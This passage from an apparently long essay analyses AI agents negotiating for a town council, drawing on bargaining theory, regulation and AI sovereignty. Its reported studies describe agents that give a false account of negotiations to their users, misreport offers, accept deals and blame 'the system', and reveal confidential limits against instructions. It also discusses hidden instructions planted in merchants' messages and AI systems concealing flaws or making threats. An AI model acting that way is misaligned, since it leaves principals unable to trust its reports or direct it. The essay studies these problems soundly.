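The European Union has two more direct bans. Its AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A fuel contract that costs 2% too much probably wouldn't count as significant harm. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under this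 act, partly because its blue tick misled people about which accounts it had verified. The Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act, aimed partly at manipulative design.

On 31 August 2026, the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, according to Mint. OpenAI has four months to comply. It will have to identify and reduce risks, including those to minors, users' mental well-being and elections. But the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and the act's ban on manipulative interfaces is written for online platforms, so the ban may not apply to ChatGPT directly. The Commission could still use the duty to reduce risks to address some manipulative interfaces.

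Much of this law protects consumers, and a town council isn't one. The council would do better to require in its contract that the provider disclose any payment from a merchant and keep such payments from influencing the agent's instructions.

The cases against Epic, Amazon and X concerned screens that looked much the same to everyone, so investigators could collect them as evidence. A chatbot writes new wording for each recommendation, and no single conversation proves that it is steering people. A regulator, or even a council, could test for steering in an afternoon using the flight experiment's method. They would keep the offers the same, change only which seller pays the provider, and see whether the recommendation changes with the payment. If it does, the machine is tracking the provider's reasons ahead of the customer's.

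## Bargaining through machines one cannot fully direct

The council haggles with merchants over oil and with the provider over the agent's rent. The terms it gets depend partly on its alternatives to a deal, and a council that can't direct its machines well usually has fewer of them. Some researchers also expect people to negotiate directly with AI systems, which would require each side to understand and believe the other.

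### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how to divide the gain. What each gets if they reach no deal is the disagreement point. Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well, and set three conditions for the agreement they would reach:

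- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If they would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that includes it.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.

Only one rule meets all three conditions. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

To prove this, we can measure each party's gain in units that put the agreement with the largest product of gains at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, the parties could draw lots between it and (1, 1), and with the right odds their expected gains would have a product above 1. Every available agreement therefore lies in a larger, symmetrical region where the gains total at most 2. The first and third conditions select (1, 1) from that region, and the second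 condition makes it the choice from the available agreements too.

When both parties value each extra pound about equally, the rule gives them the same gain in money. Suppose that renting the agent creates £10,000 of value in a winter, or 100 units of £100. Without a deal, the town could get 40 by having its officer phone merchants, and the provider could get 10 by serving someone else. If the town's share is *x*, the rule maximises:

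(*x* − 40)(100 − *x* − 10) = (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*)

This is largest at 65, halfway between 40 and 90. The town gets 65 and the provider gets 35, each 25 more than it would get without a deal.

If the town can't switch providers or run its own machine, and nobody on its staff remembers how to buy oil, its disagreement point falls to 0. The product becomes *x*(90 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 45. The provider now gets 55, although the agent is no better than before. In general, if the total value is *S* and the disagreement points are *t* for the town and *p* for the provider, the town gets (*S* + *t* − *p*)/2, so its share falls by half a unit for each unit its disagreement point falls. A country that rented its machines from abroad would lose in the same way.

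The council is £2,000 worse off, yet the officer could truthfully report that the agent has never been more valuable to it, because the town's gain over having no deal has risen from 25 to 45.

### Which fallbacks help

Some alternatives to a deal don't affect its price. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes an outside option, which a party gets by ending the talks for good, from an inside option, which it benefits from while the talks continue. A woman selling her house has an outside option if another buyer has made a fixed offer, and an inside option if she can live in the house while she negotiates.

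An outside option helps a party only if it is better than the deal the party would have got anyway. Two equally patient parties with no outside options would split the 100 evenly. If the town could get 40 by walking out, the provider could ignore the threat, because the town would do better by accepting 50. If the town could get 60 elsewhere, the provider would have to match that but not offer much more.

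The figure of 65 therefore depends on the town getting its 40 during the dispute, for example because the officer keeps buying oil by phone, or on the possibility that some accident will end the talks. If the town has only a rival's quotation worth 40, it gets 50, and it would still get 50 if the rival withdrew. The town therefore has a strong reason to keep a substitute running and a weaker one to collect quotations.

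Patience also helps in bargaining. Muthoo gives the examples of a union with a large strike fund, which can hold out longer than one without, and Britain's Coal Board, which built up a year's stock of coal before it confronted the miners. The school's tank holds three weeks' oil, so a council that starts haggling in January with the tank half empty will accept terms it would have refused in September.

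### Agents that give way, and principals who can't tell

Nash assumed equal skill, but an agent may be a worse negotiator than its opponent. Suppose the council would pay up to 80p a litre and a merchant would accept as little as 70p. Equally skilled bargainers would settle at 75p. If the council's agent settles at 78p instead, the council pays £7,500 more for its 250,000 litres, which is nearly four times what it lost to the provider.

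Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small, older OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer valued the house at $235,000. People in the same exercise typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models settled at a median of $225,000, the seller's minimum. Several models playing the seller revealed that minimum early, against their instructions.

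Shah and colleagues then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. When its instructions included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six variations. A town represented by such an agent could build up an excellent fallback and get no better deal, because the agent would bargain as though the fallback didn't exist. An agent can also give up terms that the council failed to tell it were important, such as delivery within 48 hours.

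The council may not find out that it overpaid. The officer sees a price of 78p, which is under the limit of 80p. They don't know that the merchant would have taken 75p, and the merchant has no reason to tell them. So they don't replace the agent or demand a lower rent, and the council overpays again next winter. Comparing prices with neighbouring councils would help, unless the neighbours use the same agent.

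### Hold-up and the right to decide what the contract leaves open

The council's bargaining position with the provider can weaken after it signs. Economists call it hold-up when one party spends money that is useful only in its relationship with another, and the other then presses for better terms, knowing that the money is wasted if the relationship ends.

Suppose the council could spend 20 units on training its staff to use this provider's agent and converting its delivery records to the provider's format. This would raise the value of the arrangement from 100 to 130, a net gain of 10. But if the parties then renegotiate, the provider gets half of the extra 30, so the town's share rises only from 65 to 80. A council that foresees spending 20 to gain 15 won't invest, and the two sides together lose the net gain of 10.

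Fixing the rent beforehand would solve the problem if the contract covered everything that mattered. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every situation that might arise or describe every duty precisely enough for a court to check. Writing a complete contract for an AI agent is particularly hard because an update may make the agent worse at haggling while the rent stays the same, and neither side could have described that change when they signed.

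Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built an influential theory around this problem. In their theory, owning something means having the residual control right over it, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If the provider owns the council's converted records, it can decide whether the council may take them to a rival. Suppose instead that the council owns them, and that this raises its disagreement point from 40 to 60. Its share of the 130 is then 90. It gains 25 by spending 20, so it goes ahead.

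The theory favours giving each asset to the party whose effort depends on it most, which here suggests that the council should own the records and the provider should own the model. If the council owned the model too, the provider would have little reason to invest in improving it, because customers could take the improvements to a competitor.

Providers also have reputations to protect, and one that imposes harsher terms on a council in its third winter may find it harder to sign up the next council. But having many customers also strengthens the provider's bargaining position. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a party with many similar negotiations can refuse a concession by saying it would have to offer everyone the same. The provider can say this about a discount, but a council that rents one agent has no comparable excuse.

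### Unequal agents

Merchants can use agents too, and large companies have begun to automate purchasing. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers.

The most realistic experiment on unequal agents is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees received $100 each and told Claude, in interviews of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the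 employees then exchanged the goods in person.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku both when selling and when buying. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are substantial differences given a median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was, with the same seller and buyer both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The price advantage may be slightly smaller than these estimates if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

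The experiment provides no good evidence that participants noticed the difference between Opus's and Haiku's deals, but it was too small to rule out that some did. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was even-handed and each end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. These averages are weak evidence that nobody noticed, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, complaints from people whose Haiku agents had overpaid would have cancelled out complaints from people whose Haiku agents had sold too cheaply. Satisfaction ratings avoid that problem, and they were slightly but not significantly higher for Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

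Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. But people in this market gained more from a better model than from tougher instructions.

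Instructions had a much larger effect in the 9,840 simulated procurement negotiations that Liang and Xu ran with nine models. They told both agents how costly delay was to each side. These delay costs accounted for 90% of the variation that the deliberately varied factors produced in how the agents divided the surplus. An opponent has reason to offer more to a buyer it knows can wait, but less reason to care whether the buyer's owner asked for an aggressive tone. That may explain why the effect was larger here, but it is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

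In the same simulations, stronger models avoided losing deals but did not always get better terms. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. But when the same model played both sides, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model was the worst seller against other companies' models. A council choosing an agent therefore needs to know how well the agent buys, which a general ranking of models doesn't measure.

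An earlier benchmark, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found losses for people with weaker agents. It had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. Against a strong seller, buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more than buyers with strong agents. Sellers with weak agents earned an average of 9.5% less when they faced a strong buyer. Paying 2% more would cost the council about £3,750 a winter.

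Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with larger budgets bargained less hard. They tended to accept any price under the budget, and their average discount was up to 9 percentage points smaller than that of agents with small budgets. Some revealed the budget when a seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. The models tested are now old, and the better ones avoided overpaying in this way, but a council that gives its agent a high spending limit should check whether the agent pays more because of it.

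None of these studies measured what a town would lose. Project Deal's traders were colleagues who volunteered, with little money at stake and no particular reason to trick one another. A merchant seeking a £190,000 contract would try harder, and might hide instructions to the council's agent in its messages. An officer spending that much would probably also check the price more carefully than someone who had just bought a bag of ping-pong balls. Higher stakes could therefore increase the losses or help people notice them.

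### What an involved principal gains

The experiments on unequal agents varied the model and left its user out of the negotiation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues kept the model the same and varied how much its user took part. Their test, PRESENT, covered seven bargaining games and eight models in 11,200 runs.

In the basic condition, each agent received a written description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other conditions, one of the two agents had to learn its user's preferences by asking the user, who was played by another AI model. The agent could consult the user privately at any point and needed their consent to close a deal. The user couldn't see the messages between the agents.

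| What the user did | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled or wrongly pressured the user |
|---|---|---|
| No user present | (baseline) | (not applicable) |
| Answered only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Took part in the opening consultation, then left it to the agent | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Took part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

The passive user, who resembles an officer approving whatever appears on the screen, gained nothing by being there. About half of the active user's gain came from the opening conversation, which suggests that the council would benefit from a long talk with its agent in September even if nobody could attend to it afterwards. Agents with an active user also made more offers before settling, 5.0 on average compared with 2.9, and conceded in smaller steps.

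The gains varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Gains were also not significant in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where a negotiator does well partly by finding trades that suit both sides. They were largest in the games about a single price or sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the merchants' owners took part as well, much of the council's advantage could disappear.

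The figures on how often agents misled their users are more worrying. In 13.0% of runs with an active user, the agent gave the user a false account of the negotiation or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system".

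Agents that misled their users did no better or worse in the negotiation, so a council that judged its agent by the price would not discover the problem. The council would also be relying on the agent's reports to direct it. A principal who takes part gets a better deal on average, but may be acting on false information, and may refuse a good offer because the agent misdescribed it.

How far this applies to real people is uncertain. The simulated user had exact preferences, answered immediately and never lost interest, while a council officer might give vaguer guidance or be better at spotting a lie. The simulated user was also a capable model, so some of the 13.7% may have come from its advice as a second negotiator. Pan and colleagues don't know why a user's presence changes how agents behave.

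### When being unable to give way is an advantage

Schelling held that negotiators often do better when they cannot direct their agents, contrary to the assumption made so far. In bargaining, he wrote, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

Any price between the two sides' limits is better for both than no sale. Each side would therefore give way if it were certain the other wouldn't, so a side that visibly can no longer give way wins. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he won't pay it. A seller who knows this can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

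Agents and broken communications can have the same effect. A buyer's representative is in a strong position if the directors have authorised up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months. People who can't receive messages can't be threatened, so a kidnapper gains nothing if he can't reach the victim's relatives. For a similar reason, some trucks carry signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock.

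The council's purchase shows why this is a serious challenge to the case for control. Suppose the council's agent can pay at most 71p a litre and nobody can change that limit until spring. A merchant who would accept 70p does better to sell at 71p than to lose the business, and the council saves £10,000 compared with paying 75p. If the officer could raise the limit from a phone, the merchant would wait for the officer to do it, and the better interface would have cost the council £10,000.

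The reasoning holds only when the other side can see the commitment. Schelling himself calls a commitment they can't see a needless surrender of flexibility. A merchant's agent that receives the message "my instructions don't allow more than 71p" can't tell whether it is true, because any agent can write that. In the PRESENT runs, agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of cases when they had a user, compared with 2.92% when they didn't. Doing so had almost no relation to how much they earned, which suggests that an unverifiable claim to be inflexible is worth very little.

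The council must also have chosen the commitment, and nobody else must be able to cancel it. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could find the person who took the bet and pay them to call it off. Similarly, if the provider can change the agent's instructions and earns commission from merchants, a merchant can negotiate with the provider instead, and the council's own inability to change the limit no longer protects it. A council that can't leave its provider is also committed to accepting the provider's terms.

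Even a visible and deliberate commitment can be set at the wrong level. If oil prices rise in November and no merchant will sell below 73p, an agent fixed at 71p buys nothing and the care home goes cold. The merchant's agent may also have a fixed minimum of 79p. Muthoo concludes that commitments work only when the penalty for backing down is large enough, and that if it is very large for both sides, they may well reach no deal.

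When both sides can commit themselves, one side also doesn't necessarily get everything. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models negotiators who can commit themselves because conceding carries a penalty. As that penalty becomes very large, the model predicts a single outcome, the Kalai solution, in which the two sides' gains are in a fixed proportion. The merchants would presumably learn to commit themselves too, so the council shouldn't count on saving £10,000 every winter.

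Schelling's examples depend on a good deal of control beforehand. The directors chose $16,000, understood what the limit would do and arranged for the seller to know about it. A council that can't redirect its agent because nobody knows how has given up its flexibility without getting a commitment. The council could use a limit that it sets itself, that merchants can verify, and that neither the officer nor the provider can raise during the talks. It would also need a way to buy oil if the talks failed.

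### Agreements with the machines themselves

Some researchers propose that people make agreements with AI systems. For example, a developer might offer a system resources for a purpose it chooses if it reveals that its aims differ from the ones the developer intended. Such an offer would have little point if people could inspect the system's aims and correct them. The proposal also assumes that the system has aims it would trade for, which is uncertain.

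Schelling explains why promises are hard to make even between people. A promise is needed whenever one party has to act outside the other's control and could gain by cheating. Suppose each side gets 2 if both keep their word and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side gains 1 by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, though both would have preferred 2.

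People usually rely on courts to enforce promises. Schelling observes that the right to be sued lets a corporation borrow money and sign contracts, because the other party knows it can enforce the agreement. An AI system can't sue its developer for breaking a promise, and it has no property to lose if it breaks its own.

Communication is a problem on both sides. The developer controls everything the system reads and regularly tests it with invented situations, so the system has little reason to believe that an offer is real. The developer has to rely on the system's own account of what it wants, but the system was trained to give answers that people rate highly. If neither party can tell what the other means or whether the other is serious, an agreement between them would commit them to little.

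People may also be unable to tell whether the system has kept its side of an agreement. Schelling's example is a voter who sells a vote in a secret ballot. The buyer can't see the vote, so he may have to pay only if the candidate wins, a result he can see but that also depends on many other people. An agreement could likewise reward an AI system for something testers can confirm, such as reporting a real security flaw in its own safeguards. But the system could then disclose minor flaws and keep quiet about a major one. The misreporting in PRESENT is a reason not to rely on a system's own account of whether it has kept an agreement.

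When trust is lacking, Schelling recommends breaking an agreement into small parts. Two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither risks more than one instalment. This works best between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other. A system that is about to be replaced has little of this reason to keep its promises, but its developer has more, since it may want later systems to believe its offers. A public record of promises kept to earlier systems would give later ones some evidence that the developer keeps its word.

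The ability to make promises also has a drawback. Schelling points out that a secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted. If people could bind themselves to pay AI systems, a system would have more reason to make threats to get paid.

The disagreement point, or what each side is left with if no agreement is reached, matters in these negotiations too. People can turn down an agreement they don't trust if they can stop the system safely and get the work done another way. A council that still buys one month's oil by phone each winter could refuse the system's terms and pay more for some of its oil. If it had forgotten how to buy oil that way, it would have to weigh those terms against leaving a school unheated.

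## Societies that depend on machines others direct

A council that has a dispute with its provider can go back to phoning merchants, as long as its staff still know how. Going back is harder for a country whose hospitals, ports and tax offices all rely on a few foreign AI systems, and most of its people have never dealt with the companies that run those systems.

A society directs its machines to the extent that it meets four conditions:

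- People can instruct the machines, and understand the replies, in their own language.
- The society has a say in the rules the machines follow, including what they refuse to do.
- Nobody outside the society can withdraw the machines at will.
- The society has a substitute, either another machine or trained people, that could do the work at a bearable cost.

Each condition can hold without the others, as four versions of the fuel purchase illustrate.

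| The only condition that holds | The council's position |
|---|---|
| Language | The agent speaks the town's language fluently, but a foreign company sets its rules and can switch it off, and nobody in town remembers how to buy oil |
| A say in the rules | The country's parliament votes on the agent's rules, but the agent works only in a foreign language, the provider can cancel at a day's notice, and the town has no other way to buy oil |
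| Secure access | A treaty guarantees the service for 20 years, but the agent works only in a foreign language, the provider alone sets its rules, and the town has no other way to buy oil |
| A substitute | The officer can still buy oil by phone, but the agent works only in a foreign language, under the provider's rules, and could disappear tomorrow |

A good substitute makes withdrawal less serious. It may also give the society some influence over the rules, because it improves the society's disagreement point, meaning what it would have if no agreement were reached. It does not help people who keep using a machine that misunderstands them.

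### Machines that work less well in some languages

Researchers call a language low-resource if little text in it is available for training models. For *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government services portal. They gave agents the same tasks on each site in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, completed 83.6% of the tasks in English but 68.0% in Urdu, so its failure rate nearly doubled. The completion rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was at most 7.3 percentage points lower in any other language than in English, while that of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 64.2% in English to 30.9% in Amharic. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and larger models that think for longer would probably do better.

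In one of the shopping tasks, the agent applied the user's price limit when the instruction was in English. Given the same task in Bengali, it found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item over the limit. This is more serious than the inconvenience of a failed search, because the user no longer has the control they thought they had. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

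Stronger models have smaller gaps between high- and low-resource languages. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models as agents in 23 languages. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts in high-resource languages and 44.8% in low-resource ones such as Khmer, Lao and Telugu. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 45.3% and 36.8%. Some of the difference may come from the test's translations, which reviewers rated slightly lower for low-resource languages.

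The agents also slipped into English. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to the user's language throughout 98.6% of runs in high-resource languages, but only 83.8% in low-resource ones. Many of the slips were harmless remarks like "Let me check the weather now", but users often catch mistakes by reading such remarks. Users who can't read English lose that chance, which widens the gulf of evaluation. On one set of tasks, agents working in low-resource languages also processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens as in English. A provider that charges by the token would charge a Lao-speaking council roughly twice as much for the same input.

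Having many speakers or a rich economy doesn't guarantee good service. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) compared voice agents over 4,500 calls. Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but Mandarin scored 8.4 points lower than English and Korean 14.7 points lower.

### Refusals in other languages

A society also needs machines to refuse dangerous requests in the languages its people speak, and the evidence on whether they do conflicts. *LSR* (2026) found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older test with 13 recent models and found unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap persisted for some models, including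 Mistral Large 3 (8.8 points) and the small Llama 3.1-8B (17.4 points). In the paper's main experiment, models were generally more cautious in Korean than in English.

The low-resource languages in that repeated test were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which may be better represented in training data than the West African ones. Safety also depends on the model. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score how safely models handled prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 32.2 and 76.0.

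Azime and colleagues also found that many apparent refusals were failed answers. The model hadn't detected the danger, but its reply was too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. A regulator who counted only how often the model failed to help would mistake these failures for safety, and the danger would appear once the model's grammar improved.

They also tested guardrail models, which screen people's requests for harmful content. Nearly half scored 53.1% or less in the African languages on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. These models do a different job from the classifier that reviews Claude Code's commands, but the result shows the risk for any society that hands review to a machine after seeing only English test results.

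*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared the medical advice that models gave in Hausa, a major West African language, with national guidance. The one frontier model tested followed the guidance. The smaller models that a poorly equipped clinic could run did not, although all six models in the study answered competently in English. A clinic that lost access to its frontier model and switched to a small one might therefore also lose reliable advice in Hausa.

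### When access is withdrawn

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

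Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

The government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June, it cleared Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in Anthropic's words (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. They also report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 Sol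 only to partners the administration had approved.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and a council could have used an older model to buy its oil. The order may have had a sound safety purpose. But it came without warning and did not exempt citizens of allied countries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a workshop held five days after the order, describes the main reaction abroad as concern that the United States held a "kill switch".

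Ordinary software has been withdrawn in the same way. In July 2025, after new European Union sanctions, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from its own email and documents. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

China may restrict a different kind of access. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

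If the draft takes effect, a foreign country could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the provider could cut off its access. Installing the model in that country could make access more secure, but exporters would face controls on doing so. Copies of open models that people have already downloaded would keep working.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 could not influence the decision. The US Department of Defense had a great deal of power over its supplier, but the two disagreed about who could limit what the machine did.

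The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's court petition. According to the petition, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

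In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department then ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

The department argued that a military can't depend on a tool whose maker might stop it from doing lawful work. Anthropic argued that enforcing agreed limits in good faith is not sabotage, and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

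Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law it relied on concerned sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge also found that the department violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to the company's actions regardless of its motives.

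Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

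The appeals court decided that the department may exclude a supplier whose limits it rejects. The ruling does not settle who should set the limits, and both sides have a reasonable claim. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to legislators, whom voters can remove. But laws written when surveillance needed thousands of officers may permit far too much once a machine can do the work. A company's rule can protect people until legislators update the law, but nobody elected the company, and it can drop the rule at any time.

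The department could also reject Anthropic's terms without losing access to capable models, because other companies sell them. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation. A small country that disliked the same company's rules could stop buying too, but the company would lose little business.

### Asking the public about the rules

Neither side in the dispute had asked the public which limits it wanted. Companies have tried asking the public on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The group was broadly representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules and add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

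The researchers turned the statements with broad support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses in training to judge its own answers. About half of the ideas in it overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

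The exercise did not bind Anthropic, however, and the two models were for research. The company later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. In 2025, OpenAI ran a more international exercise. It asked over 1,000 people to judge model answers and compared their views with the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed parts of the document in response, but chose which suggestions to accept.

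A company could make such exercises more binding by promising beforehand either to adopt any rule with, say, two-thirds support in every group or to publish its reasons for refusing. Requiring support in every group would also give minorities some protection against bad rules that a majority favors. But a thousand Americans can't represent people in Lagos, who may use the same model.

### Four approaches to AI sovereignty

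"AI sovereignty" is a loose name for a country's control over the AI it relies on. Stanford FSI thinks "AI agency" better describes what most governments want, which is the ability to make choices in their national interest and carry them out.

The most ambitious approach is for a country to build all its own models, data centres and chips. This could secure access and give the country control over the rules and languages, but no country is close to achieving it. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* notes that Taiwanese companies make 90% of advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has 90% of the market for the machines that print them. Stanford FSI adds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

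A cheaper approach is managed dependence, in which a country negotiates guaranteed access to foreign models and keeps several suppliers in case one fails. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and the two act independently, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. If both have to obey the same government, that chance could be as high as 10%. In June 2026, the US government restricted models from two competing American companies, so having suppliers under different governments may matter more than having many suppliers.

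Guarantees protect a country only as far as it can enforce them. It might do so by threatening to withhold minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or access to a large market. Stanford FSI warns that such a threat may work only once, because the provider will then look for other sources. Countries with nothing the United States wants would have little to bargain with.

Adapting open-weight models at home gives a country more control, because no foreign company can recall a copy the country has downloaded. The country can also train the model further on its own languages and change what it refuses. *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) describes how Singapore invested more than $50 million in a model for Southeast Asian languages after finding that commercial models served English speakers better than speakers of local languages. Singapore concentrated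 on the model and was willing to train it in data centres abroad.

Azime and colleagues trained a small classifier on African languages that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size at recognising unsafe requests. But when models had to reply to people in those languages, the best African-adapted model averaged about 56%, compared with 92.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Adaptation currently seems to work better for narrow tasks than for general conversation. A country that relies on adaptation also depends on developers continuing to release new open models.

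Countries could also form coalitions of buyers. If ten countries each account for 2% of a provider's revenue, together they can threaten to withdraw 20%. Anthony suggests that existing regional bodies, such as the African Union, could coordinate joint agreements and shared infrastructure. But each member may do better by accepting a separate deal. Stanford FSI expects that the United States would have reason to offer such deals if a coalition tried to build an alternative to American and Chinese technology.

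The right mix of these approaches depends on the task. An adapted open model, with staff who could take over, would probably be good enough to buy a town's heating oil. Finding flaws in a power grid's software before attackers do may require a frontier model, and therefore a foreign supplier. Countries that sort their tasks this way can spend their money on the ones where losing access would do the most harm.

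### Governments and their own citizens

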